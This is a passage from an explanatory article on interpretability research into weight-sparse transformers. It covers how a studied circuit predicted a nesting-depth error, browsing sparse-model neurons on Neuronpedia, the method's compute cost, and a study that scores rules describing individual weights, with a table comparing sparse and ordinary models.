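Understanding one circuit in this detail can reveal where the model will fail. One model computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but the same two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05. The researchers predicted that the model would miscalculate the nesting depth in long lists, and it did. Similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake.

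Neuronpedia's release page for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* lets users browse the MLP neurons of one weight-sparse model by layer. These neurons' pages should be clearer than those of ordinary neurons, but some will still mix meanings. When the researchers checked the units of the quotation-mark circuit on the full range of training text, only some had exactly one meaning. In more complicated tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things.

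The method takes too much computing power to use on large models at present. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model of similar ability, and the researchers do not expect such models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two. Changing the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the ordinary model predicted. The researchers call these results preliminary.

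### A description for each weight

The newest browsing project looks at a neuron's individual connections rather than the whole neuron. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tries to describe when a single weight matters in two weight-sparse models and two ordinary ones. The project is on a site called Weightpedia.

The researchers set each sampled weight to zero in turn and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for recognising those tokens, each written as a short program. A rule might be "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

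A good rule applies in the places where the weight matters and not in the places where it doesn't. Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.002, which recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves an increase of 0.009, which recovers 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% minus 10%), so this rule scores 80%. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 75% and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

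Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested the winning rules on new text, first on one sample and then on ten. The average score across the ten had to be reliably high. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight-sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
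| Ordinary story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on general text, about one weight in eight seemed to have a clear rule on the text used to find that rule, but only one in 250 passed the strictest test. Many of these weights have so little effect that a rule can score well by chance.
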